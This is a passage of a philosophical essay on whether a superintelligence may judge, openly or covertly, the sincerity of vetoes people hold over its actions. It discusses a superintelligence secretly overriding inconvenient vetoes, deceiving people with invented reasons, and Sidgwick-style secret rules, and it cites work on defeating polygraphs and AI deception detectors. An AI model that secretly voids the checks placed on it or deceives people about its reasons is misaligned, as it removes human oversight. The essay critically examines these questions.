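But the violinist would fail too if he would never have moved to the lane without her scheme. He would lose his protection because of a plan he knew nothing about. The daughter would be in the same position. Even the owner has a case if her hatred of lorries is now permanent, because the road would truly make her miserable. Many ordinary attachments also began with money. A farmer may have planted an orchard for the subsidy and come to love it over thirty years.

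Baum's paper helps explain why more information about people's minds wouldn't settle these cases. Teaching ethics changes what students value, and most people think that is fine. Baum argues that separating good manipulation from bad requires a standard of its own. That standard can't come from society's combined values, because it helps determine what those values will be. The superintelligence could establish exactly how the owner came to hate lorries, but somebody would still have to decide whether she should lose her veto because of that history.

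### How draft boards judged sincerity

American draft boards had to judge people's sincerity without any model of their minds. The law excused conscientious objectors from combat, which also attracted people who merely wanted to stay out of a war. Congressman Thomas Scott had predicted in the debate on the Bill of Rights that once religion declined, "the generality of persons will have recourse to these pretexts".

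Early objectors sometimes proved their sincerity by what they would endure. *How Conscientious Objectors Killed the Draft* (Raley, 2020) describes how the governor of Virginia ordered George Washington to keep Quakers on bread and water until they agreed to fight. Washington replied that they would rather be whipped to death. Such evidence is very hard to fake, but an authority can get it only by mistreating honest people.

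Over time the authorities came to rely on membership of a church known for its pacifism, which was easier to check. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Seeger* (1965) weakened this check by widening the range of beliefs that qualified. An objector now needed a sincere belief that filled the same place in his life as belief in God fills in a religious person's. Boards could not reject a belief because they thought it false or incomprehensible, but they had to decide whether the objector truly held it, which the Court called the threshold question in every case.

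In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court had already called sincerity the ultimate question in these cases. But much more depended on it once almost any deep moral belief could qualify.

Daniel Seeger's sincerity was easy to accept because he had studied Quaker beliefs closely and spent his spare time working for a Quaker service organisation. For harder cases, appeal boards could call on hearing officers and the FBI. Most claims began at one of more than 4,000 local boards, whose members read the applicant's form. According to *Problems of Proof in Conscientious Objector Cases* (Field, 1972), the form asked the applicant to describe his belief, where he got it and how he had shown it in his life.

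Boards also looked at timing. A claim made shortly before induction into the army could look like calculated evasion. The law didn't let boards reject a claim just for being late, but Field cites studies of draft boards suggesting that timing could be critical. Letters from people who knew the applicant also helped. A former student quoted in Bethel at War's *The Draft and Conscientious Objection at Bethel College* recalled that his girlfriend agreed to be a witness at his hearing, although she didn't fully share his views.

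An applicant could prepare for all of this. The Central Committee for Conscientious Objectors, a support group, published a handbook that urged men to take full advantage of the *Seeger* ruling and told atheists to write about what they believed instead of what they didn't. In *A Historian's Engagement* (2000), David Schalk recalls five years as a draft counsellor. Even Field's law review article advises applicants to keep submitting references, because references had helped others.

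Much of this advice helped honest men. Without it, an atheist with a deep horror of killing might have filled the form with his doubts about God and lost his claim. The same advice would have helped a man who was only afraid of dying in Vietnam.

Raley reports that appeals against draft classifications rose from 4 per 1,000 in 1965 to 102 per 1,000 in 1969. In 1970 the Supreme Court accepted purely ethical objections to war, and the draft authorities received 100,000 applications in a month. By 1972 they were classifying more men as conscientious objectors than they sent into the army.

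Raley thinks these rulings did much to destroy the draft. The figures fit that account, but they can't show how many applicants were insincere. The war had grown larger and less popular, so more men had honest reasons to refuse it, and the appeals covered every kind of classification. The authorities sent their boards no instructions about *Seeger*, and some men who might have qualified never applied because they hadn't heard of the ruling. We don't know how accurate the boards were, because nobody could check their verdicts against what the applicants believed.

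### Reading the body

The polygraph was supposed to replace this guesswork with measurement. It records breathing, sweating and circulation. In a common version, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to control questions, which should make almost anybody uneasy. Stronger reactions to the questions about the crime suggest guilt.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report from the US National Academies, found that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth well above chance, but well below perfection. It was much more critical of using them to screen employees. In its hypothetical example of 10,000 staff, including 10 spies, a test set to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people, while one set to flag only 39 innocent people would miss 8 of the spies. An investigator may eventually find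 the 8 spies among the 1,606 people flagged by the first test, but a filter that cancelled the veto of everyone flagged would take it from about 200 honest people for each spy.

The report also warned that people might learn to beat the test. Charles Honts, David Raskin and John Kircher had tested this in an experiment published in 1994. They recruited 120 people from the general public, 20 of them innocent of a staged crime and 100 guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty people in either a physical technique, such as pressing their toes to the floor, or a mental one, counting backwards in sevens. The trained people used these techniques during the control questions, which made the later comparison misleading.

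About half of the trained volunteers beat the test. The mental technique worked as well as the physical one, and the examiners found both hard to detect. A staged crime involves much less fear than a real one, so the exact rate may not apply to real cases. Still, the volunteers could beat the test just by thinking, because they only had to change the reaction that the examiner used for comparison and didn't have to hide any sign of guilt.

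### How well AI detects lies now

Current AI systems are poor at judging whether a stranger is lying. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), Markowitz and Levine gave four language models 700 true and false statements from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating and people's opinions of their friends. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as people usually manage, compared with 50% for guessing.

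Markowitz and Levine also gave the models academic work on seven theories of deception. Letting the models look up passages from this work made no difference to their accuracy, but the choice of theory greatly changed which mistakes they made. They classified 32% of statements as truthful under one theory and 88% under another. If a filter used such a system, the person who chose the theory would largely decide how many objectors it classified as truthful.

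The type of statement also affects whether an AI believes it. Michigan State University (2025) describes an earlier series of 12 experiments with more than 19,000 simulated AI judges. The AI tended to believe people talking about their friends and to disbelieve people answering questions about cheating. An objector facing an official inquiry sounds more like the second group, whether or not she is honest.

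Programs trained specifically to spot lies do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 such models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Researchers who score statements by hand get similar results, and large language models haven't improved on older methods. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%.

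Suppose a filter judged 950 sincere vetoes and 50 malicious ones with that accuracy for both groups. It would reject about 243 of the sincere vetoes and let through about 13 of the malicious ones. That makes about 256 mistakes, while trusting everybody would produce only 50. Loconte and colleagues found a similar problem when 90% of statements belonged to one class. The average model was right 83.6% of the time, but always guessing the larger class would have been right 90% of the time.

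Even 74.4% may be too high. Only about one in eight of the research reports used statements whose truth somebody could fully verify, and models became less accurate when researchers tested them on a different dataset. Most of the research also concerned invented stories, such as fake reviews, but the owner of the strip may describe the lorries and her garden accurately and lie only about why she objects. These systems are also easy to mislead. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that people who rewrote statements with feedback from a detector cut its score from 0.86 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

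Knowing the person may help a lot in detecting lies. *How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user* describes a test in which two AI models already familiar with one user read 25 pairs of statements about that user's life. Each model picked the true statement in 24 pairs. This is very weak evidence, because the test involved one person, and choosing between a truth and a lie is easier than judging a single statement. But the test is closer to the proposal than the other studies, since the superintelligence would start from a detailed model of the veto-holder.

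None of these results puts a limit on a superintelligence. The ceiling that Loconte and colleagues describe applies to programs that read a few paragraphs by a stranger, and words may not contain enough information to do better. A system that knew someone's history, habits and brain could have far more evidence. It might notice that the owner of the strip never closes her windows when lorries pass, or that her interest in noise rises and falls with the price of land. A superintelligence could plausibly remove the errors caused by poor measurement, but it would need to remove nearly all of them, because one wrongly accepted veto can still block an action.

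### What better measurement would leave unsettled

People often act from several motives at once, and even perfect measurement may not show which one is responsible. Suppose a father vetoes a building on a field where his daughter plays, and he also dislikes the neighbour who would profit from it. If his concern for the field and his dislike each have a weight of 3, and the trouble of objecting has a weight of 5, neither motive alone would make him object, but together they do.

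He would have allowed the building if he had felt no spite, so his veto looks malicious. But he would also have allowed it if his daughter had played somewhere else, so the veto looks like an attempt to protect her. Even a superintelligence that knows all three numbers exactly needs a rule for such cases. Rejecting every veto that involves some spite would exclude a great many ordinary neighbours, while accepting any that involves some real harm would let through most extortionists who live near the road.

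People's intentions also change with how and when they face a choice. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments have produced circular preferences like this, and someone who has them may have no single favourite for a model to find. The woman with the kitchen window might likewise refuse £10,000 one morning while sitting in her garden and accept it on the day her mortgage payment is due, and a perfect model would predict both answers.

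The phrase "if no concession could follow" makes this worse because it could describe many situations. The law might forbid payment, the villages might have no money, or the idea of payment might never have occurred to her. She might block the road out of anger if someone had refused to pay her, but let it through if she had never thought of asking. Whoever designs the test has to choose one of these situations, and her veto may depend on the choice.

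Arbital suggests that one way to help a person with circular preferences is to work out what she would ask for if she knew they were circular. But her answer might vary wildly depending on how someone explained the problem to her, and in that case the page falls back on simpler methods, such as letting her choose her own pizza toppings. For a veto, that would mean accepting whatever she says, and the extortionist could say the same thing.

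Finally, people disagree about where a hard bargain becomes extortion. The woman with the kitchen window would lose £8,000 from a road worth £100,000 to the villages. Any price between those figures would leave both sides better off. She would block the road even with no prospect of payment, so she passes the counterfactual test whether she asks for £9,000 or £99,000. Some people would call the higher price extortion, and others would say she is entitled to whatever the villages will pay for her consent.

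By contrast, the owner of the strip doesn't mind the road, so she fails the test even if she asks for only £500. Yet surveyors often start from a third of the value her land adds, and no scan of her mind could show whether that share is right.

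## Would covert sincerity assessment be legitimate?

Covert sincerity assessment means judging from a model of someone's mind, without her knowledge, whether her veto is honest. Even a method that never made a mistake could be illegitimate, because people may have a right not to have anyone judge them this way. Much depends on what they know about it. There are three possible arrangements:

- Open assessment: people know that the superintelligence judges their sincerity from a model of them, and they know how.
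- Undisclosed test: they know that it judges their sincerity, but not how.
- Covert assessment: they don't know that it judges their sincerity at all.

The two women on the lane would receive different notices about the road under each kind of assessment. Under open assessment, they would read that a veto counts only if the superintelligence predicts that the objector would still object with no hope of payment, and how it makes that prediction. Under an undisclosed test, they would read only that it will check whether any objection is sincere. Under covert assessment, they would read only that each of them has a veto.

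Covert assessment hides the whole practice from veto-holders, whereas someone whose phone the police are tapping can still read the law that allows it. The equivalent for vetoes would be to disclose that sincerity is assessed and keep only the test secret. Covert assessment would also be hard to run without lying. If the road goes ahead, the owner of the ransom strip will know that her veto failed and ask why. The superintelligence would have to invent a reason, such as a missing document, or refuse to answer and make everyone suspicious.

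### What reading minds would achieve

The best reason to assess sincerity is that extortion has victims. If an extortionist holds up a cure, patients die while he waits for his money, and protecting his privacy seems a poor reason to let them die.

That is a reason to read his mind, but not by itself a reason to do so secretly. Secrecy helps only against extortionists who would beat a test they knew about, for example by altering their own minds or recruiting someone who really loves quiet. Suppose that 1,000 actions each attract one extortionist, who has a 1% chance of passing an open assessment and a 0.1% chance of passing a covert one. Secrecy then saves about nine of the 1,000 actions from being vetoed. If each action attracted 8,000 malicious vetoes, secrecy would save almost none, because about eight vetoes per action would pass even a covert assessment.

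Covert assessment can also cost the victims money. The villages don't know that the superintelligence will ignore the strip owner's veto, so they may give her £20,000 to withdraw it. The superintelligence couldn't warn them without revealing the assessment. If the strip owner had known about the assessment, she might never have objected.

Another argument for reading minds is that it spares honest people trouble. The woman with the kitchen window wouldn't need a surveyor, and a religious objector wouldn't have to explain his faith to officials. People who write badly would benefit most. Still, some people would rather answer a hundred questions, because they can choose what to say. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) describes privacy as an ability as well as a right, since it lets people decide what to reveal about themselves.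 People keep some of that ability in an interview, but a complete model of their minds would remove it entirely.

A superintelligence that acts on people's extrapolated wishes has to model their minds first, so it may already have information showing that the strip's owner doesn't mind lorries. But institutions often have to disregard information they have. A judge who has seen an unlawfully obtained confession may have to decide the case as if it didn't exist. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires organisations to use personal data only for specified purposes, with consent or some other legitimate basis in law. Designers could try to prevent the part of the system that counts vetoes from using what the system learns while helping people. This might be difficult, but the difficulty wouldn't justify using that information to assess vetoes.

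### Right only if nobody finds out

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of secret moral rules in *Methods of Ethics*. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce. An act can do more harm if people hear about it, because they may copy it or stop trusting each other. He concluded that it could be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world." He admitted that ordinary people reject this idea, but he thought their rejection was useful and wrote that the doctrine that secret morality is expedient should itself stay secret.

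*Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick's view that some acts are right only if they are kept secret. In one of its examples, a soldier who has deserted faces life in prison and begs for mercy because he has two small children. The general quietly gives him work behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If other fathers learned that they could desert without being punished, the army would fight less well, so the general's mercy is right only if it stays secret.

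In a harsher example, a surgeon could let a patient die on the operating table and use his organs to save four others without anyone suspecting. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing him would be right if the secrecy were perfect and the surgeon never did it in riskier circumstances. They add that because real doctors have weaknesses and can't be so certain, it is probably better to tell them, even in private, never to consider it.

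Covert assessment is more like the surgeon's secret than the general's. The general spares the soldier a punishment, but the superintelligence would take away a protection the veto-holder thinks she has.

Human limits keep this doctrine fairly harmless in practice. Sidgwick expected real cases to be rare, warned that concealment damages people's habits of truthfulness, and noticed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience. A superintelligence might keep a secret from billions of people and predict the effects of each deception far better than a surgeon could. The usual reasons for caution would then apply to it less, but its builders would have more to fear. They would have to create a system that deceives people whenever it calculates that deception is best, and they could not easily check its calculations because it would also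 have reason to hide its mistakes.

A system that approves of secret rules is also hard to believe about anything else. Singer once argued that people in rich countries should give away most of what they can spare, and later promoted a target of about 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer still holds the stricter view and hides it because it puts people off. Caplan may be wrong about Singer, but the article on secrecy uses almost exactly this case as an example of when to recommend less in public than one believes. People would have little reason to believe a superintelligence with the same principles if it promised that it never reads anyone's motives.

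### One rule for officials, another for the public

Legal systems sometimes give officials different instructions from those they give the public. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, imagines a society with the public in one soundproof room and officials in another. Lawmakers send the public conduct rules to guide their behavior, and send officials decision rules to guide their judgments. Dan-Cohen calls this acoustic separation.

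Hiding judges' instructions from the public would solve an old problem with duress, the defence that someone committed a crime because of a threat. If people know that courts accept the defence, some will give in to threats too easily. If courts reject it, they punish people for yielding to pressure that the judge might also have yielded to. With the instructions hidden, lawmakers could tell the public that threats are no excuse while telling judges to accept the defence.

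For vetoes, the conduct rule might be that anyone may block an action that harms her. The decision rule would be to ignore the veto if a model of her mind shows that she wants money. Dan-Cohen points out that people are unlikely to complain when the hidden rule is more lenient than the public one, because nobody minds escaping a punishment she expected. But covert assessment is harsher than the public rule. The woman with the kitchen window may have bought her house because she believed she could stop a road, and if the model is wrong about her, she loses something she relied on.

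This reasoning would better support a secret rule for accepting vetoes that the published criteria reject. For example, the superintelligence could quietly respect a religious objection that no document could prove. Somebody would still lose, because other people may badly need the blocked action.

Dan-Cohen doubts that even the sealed rooms he imagines could keep the decision rules secret, since people might guess them from the pattern of verdicts. He also doesn't go as far as endorsing sending different rules to different audiences. He concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law, but that this doesn't settle whether it is legitimate.

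### Rules that could be stated openly

The publicity condition requires that a rule exercised over people could be openly stated to them. Immanuel Kant gave a version of it in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he argued that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it or turn everybody against it. John Rawls made publicity part of his theory of justice, in which people choose the principles of their society knowing that everyone will know them. Bernard Gert applied a similar condition to morality in general, and held that everyone subject to moral judgment must understand what morality forbids.

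This still allows some secrecy. The government can announce that it carries out surprise restaurant inspections, and explain why, without announcing the dates, which would defeat the purpose. The political scientist Dennis Thompson stated the general principle in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep a policy secret only if it decides openly that such policies should be secret. Unlike covert assessment, an undisclosed test can meet this standard.

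Sidgwick gives an example of a deception that people could accept openly. Someone who votes by secret ballot may lie when asked how he voted, because the lie protects the secrecy that everyone wanted. He could recommend this to the whole electorate, whereas recommending covert assessment to the people it covers would reveal it, and it would no longer be covert.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the publicity condition assumes what it should prove. Ethics asks what a person ought to do, and a definition that allows only public answers excludes some possible answers in advance. This is a fair point about the general and his deserter, but it is weaker against a rule that one body uses to govern billions of people, who have to plan their lives around it. Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) also notes that De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong reasons to support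 transparency in ethics most of the time.

Another of Sidgwick's replies concerns Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Sidgwick points out that a man may choose to stay celibate, although humanity would die out if everyone did, because he can safely assume that most people won't. A superintelligence could defend covert assessment in a similar way, since few others could copy it. But this doesn't answer the main objection, which is that covert assessment works only if the veto-holder has a false belief about her own protection. Cholbi, in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it. In the case of covert assessment, those people would be the ones living under it.

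Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. He thought it suited an elite that managed people who weren't allowed to understand the principles behind their treatment. The comparison would be much weaker if people could be sure that a superintelligence, unlike many colonial officials, knew best and wanted nothing for itself. They want a veto because they can't be sure, and covert assessment would remove one of the ways they could find out.

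### Freedom of thought and mental privacy

Legal protections for the mind depend on which right a mind-reading system would interfere with. International human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute, so no public benefit can justify violating it. Privacy is a relative right, which the law can limit for a legitimate purpose if the limit is necessary and proportionate.

Ienca and Andorno propose a right to mental privacy and ask whether it should be absolute. They quote the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who wants to ban probing anyone's mind against her will, even with a court order or for national security. Ienca and Andorno see good initial reasons to allow a painless scan with a warrant when someone has probably committed or planned a serious crime. They are less sure once they consider the right not to incriminate oneself, because a suspect's right to refuse to speak protects her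 very little if investigators can take the answer straight from her brain.

The legal scholar Nita Farahany also separates the two rights. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), she argues for a right to cognitive liberty, meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experience. She treats freedom of thought as a narrow, absolute right and mental privacy as a broader one that can be limited. On this view, a superintelligence that learned whether someone minds lorries might intrude on that person's mental privacy without violating their freedom of thought.

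Ienca and Andorno's proposed right covers information that a device records from the brain. A superintelligence might not need a device, because it could infer the same information from how someone lives. *Neurorights*, an article comparing legal reforms, uses a wider definition that includes inferences about mental states. UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is similarly wide. According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions, it covers eye movements, heart rate and other data from which somebody could infer a mental state. A record of when the strip's owner shuts her windows might count as such data too.

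Under the recommendation, governments should require explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects such data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. They should also prevent arbitrary or unlawful surveillance of mental states. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that consent must be free and informed. Farahany co-chaired the group that drafted the text, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. The recommendation isn't binding (UN News, 2025) and wasn't written for vetoes over a superintelligence. But covert assessment would clearly conflict with it, because people can't opt in to an assessment they don't know about, and a secret rule hardly counts as a legal basis.

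The best reply is a good defence of open assessment, and probably of an undisclosed test, but not of covert assessment, because the veto-holder never knew that casting a veto would expose her mind. The reply is that people judge each other's motives all the time, as draft boards did and as judges, employers and neighbours do. A person who casts a veto also makes her motives relevant, much as someone who sues over an injury may have to let a doctor examine her. The superintelligence could read no more than it needs and tell humans only yes or no.

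Covert assessment has one advantage. Under open assessment, the woman with the kitchen window may become afraid of her own thoughts. She might try not to wonder what the villages would pay, in case the model detects it. Wallace-Wolf (2021) argues in *Think Again* that people have a moral interest in thinking freely, including forming beliefs and intentions that turn out to be mistaken or odious. Someone who doesn't know about the assessment can think what she likes. But this benefit lasts only while the assessment stays secret. If she found out, she would have to wonder what else the superintelligence was reading, and she could no longer trust a promise that it had stopped.

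If assessment is open, designers can reduce this fear by explaining that wondering about money doesn't count against anyone, because a daydream about £10,000 wouldn't change the test's result.

### Is voiding a veto a punishment?

If voiding a veto punishes someone for what she thinks, it may be wrong however accurately the superintelligence reads her. Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), rejects as inadequate the common explanations that the law can't punish thoughts because they are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. A firm intention to kill can be as dangerous as reckless driving, and it can be wicked and provable. Mind-reading would make proof much easier, so anyone who wants to protect thoughts needs a better reason.

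Mendlow bases his argument against punishing thoughts on two principles. The first is a right of mental integrity, which protects people from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. Even if a device could remove a criminal intention without any other damage, the state would wrong a person by using it on her merely because her intention was wicked. The second principle, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish a type of wrong only if it may in principle use force to stop that wrong just because it is wrong. Theft meets this condition because the police may seize stolen goods from a thief. But since the state may not forcibly remove an intention just because it is wicked, it may not punish anyone for having one, as punishment would be an indirect way of controlling thought.

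Mendlow says that the government can question someone who intends to commit a crime, follow her and put her under surveillance without invading her mental integrity. His objection therefore doesn't apply to merely reading a veto-holder's motives.

Voiding the strip owner's veto probably isn't a punishment either. Punishment, as Mendlow uses the word, imposes terrible consequences and expresses severe condemnation. She is neither jailed nor fined, and loses only the chance to hold up the road for money. Immigration authorities may likewise refuse to recognise a marriage entered only for a visa, and this refusal isn't in itself a criminal penalty. Mendlow says that his constraint doesn't apply outside criminal law, and that it may not apply to some lighter punishments.

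The owner has also acted, by casting the veto. Mendlow (2020) argues in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* that punishment should always target the criminal action, never the accompanying state of mind as a separate wrong. Theft requires an intent to steal, but a court punishes the theft. Similarly, the filter could void an extortionate veto without condemning the owner for greed.

It would be different if the superintelligence took away someone's veto before she used it, because a model showed that she would abuse it. CEV's fallback is close to this, because it excludes people for what they would do with unchecked power, not for anything they have done. Mendlow thinks the state could in principle even detain people because of their thoughts, if nothing less would protect the public, but he doubts that it could ever show that nothing less would. The superintelligence could usually wait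 until someone cast a malicious veto and void it then, so it would rarely be justified in acting earlier.

A fine for extortion would also come closer to punishment. It would be easier to justify fining the owner for lying than for wanting money.

Brennan-Marquez (2019), in *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish*, doesn't accept Mendlow's second principle. Brennan-Marquez agrees that punishing and controlling are linked but thinks the link runs the other way. If so, a ban on controlling thoughts wouldn't by itself imply a ban on punishing them. Thoughts would then be less protected, so this view gives nobody a new reason to object to voiding a veto.

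### The model might be somebody

A model detailed enough to predict what a woman would do might itself be a mind that can suffer. Nick Bostrom discusses this danger in *Superintelligence* (2014) and calls it mind crime. To test an objection to the road, the superintelligence might run the model through many situations, such as a morning with the lorries or a world where the villages have no money. If the model has experiences, each run could create someone who believes she is losing her quiet kitchen, and then delete her. Modelling a thousand objectors in a thousand situations each would make a million such people.

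This problem may never arise, because predictions don't always need that much detail. A husband can often tell what his wife will order in a restaurant without creating another person in his mind. Yudkowsky has suggested looking for a test that reliably identifies some computations as definitely not people, even if it leaves others in doubt. The superintelligence could then use only models that pass. Nobody has such a test, though, and simpler models would probably make more mistakes about motives, while a filter facing thousands of malicious vetoes can make almost none.

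Openness doesn't remove the problem, because the woman can agree to an assessment of herself but may not be able to agree on behalf of a copy that has to live through it. Openness would at least let outsiders examine the models and ask for simpler ones, whereas under covert assessment they wouldn't know there was a copy to speak for.

### Agreeing in advance to a test you can't see

People often agree to things without knowing all the details. Athletes accept drug tests without knowing the day, and patients join medical trials without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo. Similar consent could justify an undisclosed test. Before anyone knows where the roads will go, the owner of the strip is as likely as anyone to need a cure that an extortionist might block, so she has good reason to accept the test.

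Arbital notes that two scientists who disagree about an electron's mass can still agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence, and that this is easier before the AI has produced an answer. Similarly, people could agree on a sincerity test before they know whose vetoes it will reject.

Veto-holders' agreement to be tested means little if they have no alternative. If a woman who refuses the test loses her veto, she is choosing between having her mind read and having no protection. A fairer system would offer her another way to qualify, such as ordinary evidence together with a binding promise never to take payment. Once she accepted the test, she would also have to remain subject to it. If she could refuse at any time, a freedom Inside Privacy describes for neurotechnology, an extortionist could withdraw her consent the day before she cast her veto. She could still switch to the other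 route, but she would have to give up the money.

Children and people born later never agreed to the test, so each would need to choose as an adult. Billions of people won't all agree, either, and if everyone had a veto over the test itself, one extortionist could block it. Consent can therefore justify testing only those who accept the test.

Anyone who agrees to covert assessment knows that it may happen, which turns the arrangement into an undisclosed test. Dan-Cohen half-seriously wonders whether a device that causes selective amnesia could keep his two rooms separate when people move between them. With such a device, people could consent to the assessment and then forget about it, but they could no longer withdraw their consent or complain.

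A superintelligence might instead claim that people would agree if they understood the matter fully. That may be true, but its only evidence would be its own models of them, and nobody else could check the claim without learning the secret.

### Appealing against your own mind

Suppose the superintelligence tells the woman with the kitchen window that she would drop her objection if nobody could pay her. She denies it, but an extortionist would too. She may even be wrong about her own motives. It is hard to see what evidence she could offer against a superintelligence that claims to know her better than she knows herself.

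A veto-holder whose veto is rejected would still need a way to appeal. If 950 of 1,000 vetoes are sincere and the test correctly classifies 99% of each group, it rejects about 10 sincere vetoes and 50 malicious ones, so roughly one in six rejected vetoes would be sincere.

She could start with the facts behind the model. If the superintelligence has noticed that she never closes her window when lorries pass, she can show that the latch is broken. The EU Charter gives people a right to see the data collected about them and to have mistakes corrected. This works well under open assessment, but under an undisclosed test, someone else may have to argue for her. Britain already uses special advocates, lawyers who can see secret evidence in some cases but generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. This is better than nothing, but a lawyer who can't ask her about the latch may never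 learn that it is broken.

Alternatively, she could sign a binding promise that neither she nor anyone connected with her will ever take a payment. The model predicts that she would withdraw if no payment could follow, so if she still vetoes the road, the prediction was wrong. She can make this appeal without seeing how the test works. Like the ban on payment, the promise deters extortionists but not spoilants, so it can rebut a finding of extortion but not one of spite.

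Philip Pettit's work gives a reason to allow appeals even when the verdicts are good. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is unfree for this reason. On Pettit's account, power does not dominate people if it has to follow their interests, and they must be able to contest its decisions to ensure that it does. A superintelligence that secretly voided only extortionate vetoes would be like the kind master, because people's safety would depend on its continuing to behave well.

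Someone sympathetic to secrecy might appoint a few trusted people to know about the covert assessment and challenge its verdicts on everyone else's behalf. This would be much better than no oversight. But the woman couldn't tell them about her latch or sign a promise, because she wouldn't know she had anything to appeal.

### When the restrained power judges the restraint

A veto exists to stop the superintelligence from doing something it would otherwise do. If the superintelligence also decides which vetoes are sincere, it can override an inconvenient one by judging it insincere. Under covert assessment, nobody could easily tell an honest system from one that voids any veto it finds inconvenient, because in both cases some vetoes succeed, some fail, and the people whose vetoes fail get a plausible explanation.

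A veto that the superintelligence may secretly ignore gives people little protection unless they can trust it to judge their motives honestly, even when the verdict goes against its plans. If they can trust it that far, they may not need a veto. In a middle case, they trust it to describe their motives accurately but not to decide what should happen to them, because a system could be truthful about people and still have bad plans for them. Its reading of their motives would then be useful, but they would need some evidence that it was truthful.

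Constitutional courts face a similar problem because they are part of the state they restrain, and politicians often choose their judges. They can still protect people, because the judges don't answer to the ministers whose decisions they review, and because they publish their reasons for others to criticise. Designers could have sincerity assessed by a separate system that is built by different people and has no stake in the vetoed project. Outsiders could test its accuracy with vetoes from volunteers whose motives they know, though a system that models people well might recognise the volunteers. They could also count how often it rejects vetoes that threaten the superintelligence's largest projects.

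All these checks can work while the details of the test are kept from veto-holders, provided that some independent body can examine those details. A sealed commitment would help by preventing anyone from changing the test unnoticed. If the assessment itself is secret, the public can't demand any of these safeguards, and the superintelligence or its designers would choose whoever checked the assessment.

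### Which arrangements the arguments permit

The strongest arguments for assessing sincerity don't require secrecy. Hiding the practice from everyone in order to void their vetoes is justifiable only if secrecy is judged entirely by its results, and even then someone would have to show that it did more good than harm.

| Argument | Open assessment | Undisclosed test | Covert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
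| Extortion has victims | Yes | Yes | Only if secrecy stops extortion that the others miss |
| Reading minds spares honest people trouble | Yes | Yes | Yes, but secrecy adds little |
| The system knows people's motives anyway | Only with a separate reason to use them | Only with a separate reason to use them | Only with a separate reason to use them |
| Secret morality (Sidgwick; de Lazari-Radek and Singer) | If it has the best results | If it has the best results | If it has the best results |
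| Acoustic separation (Dan-Cohen) | Yes | Yes | At most to accept extra vetoes |
| Publicity condition (Kant, Rawls) | Yes | If the authorities announce and defend the secrecy | No |
| "Government House" objection (Williams) | Yes | If people can help decide what stays hidden | No |
| Uncontested power (Pettit) | With an appeal | With an independent appeal | No |
| Mental privacy (Ienca and Andorno, Farahany, UNESCO) | With consent or a proportionate law | With consent or a proportionate law | No |
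| Absolute ban on involuntary mind-reading (Wolpe) | Volunteers only | Volunteers only | No |
| Ban on punishing thought (Mendlow) | To void a veto, not to punish a motive | To void a veto, not to punish a motive | No objection to the voiding itself |
| The model might be a mind | Only with models that are not minds | Only with models that are not minds | Only with models that are not minds |
| Advance consent | For those who accept it | For those who accept it | No |
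| The restrained power judges the restraint | With an independent judge | If an independent judge can see the test | No |
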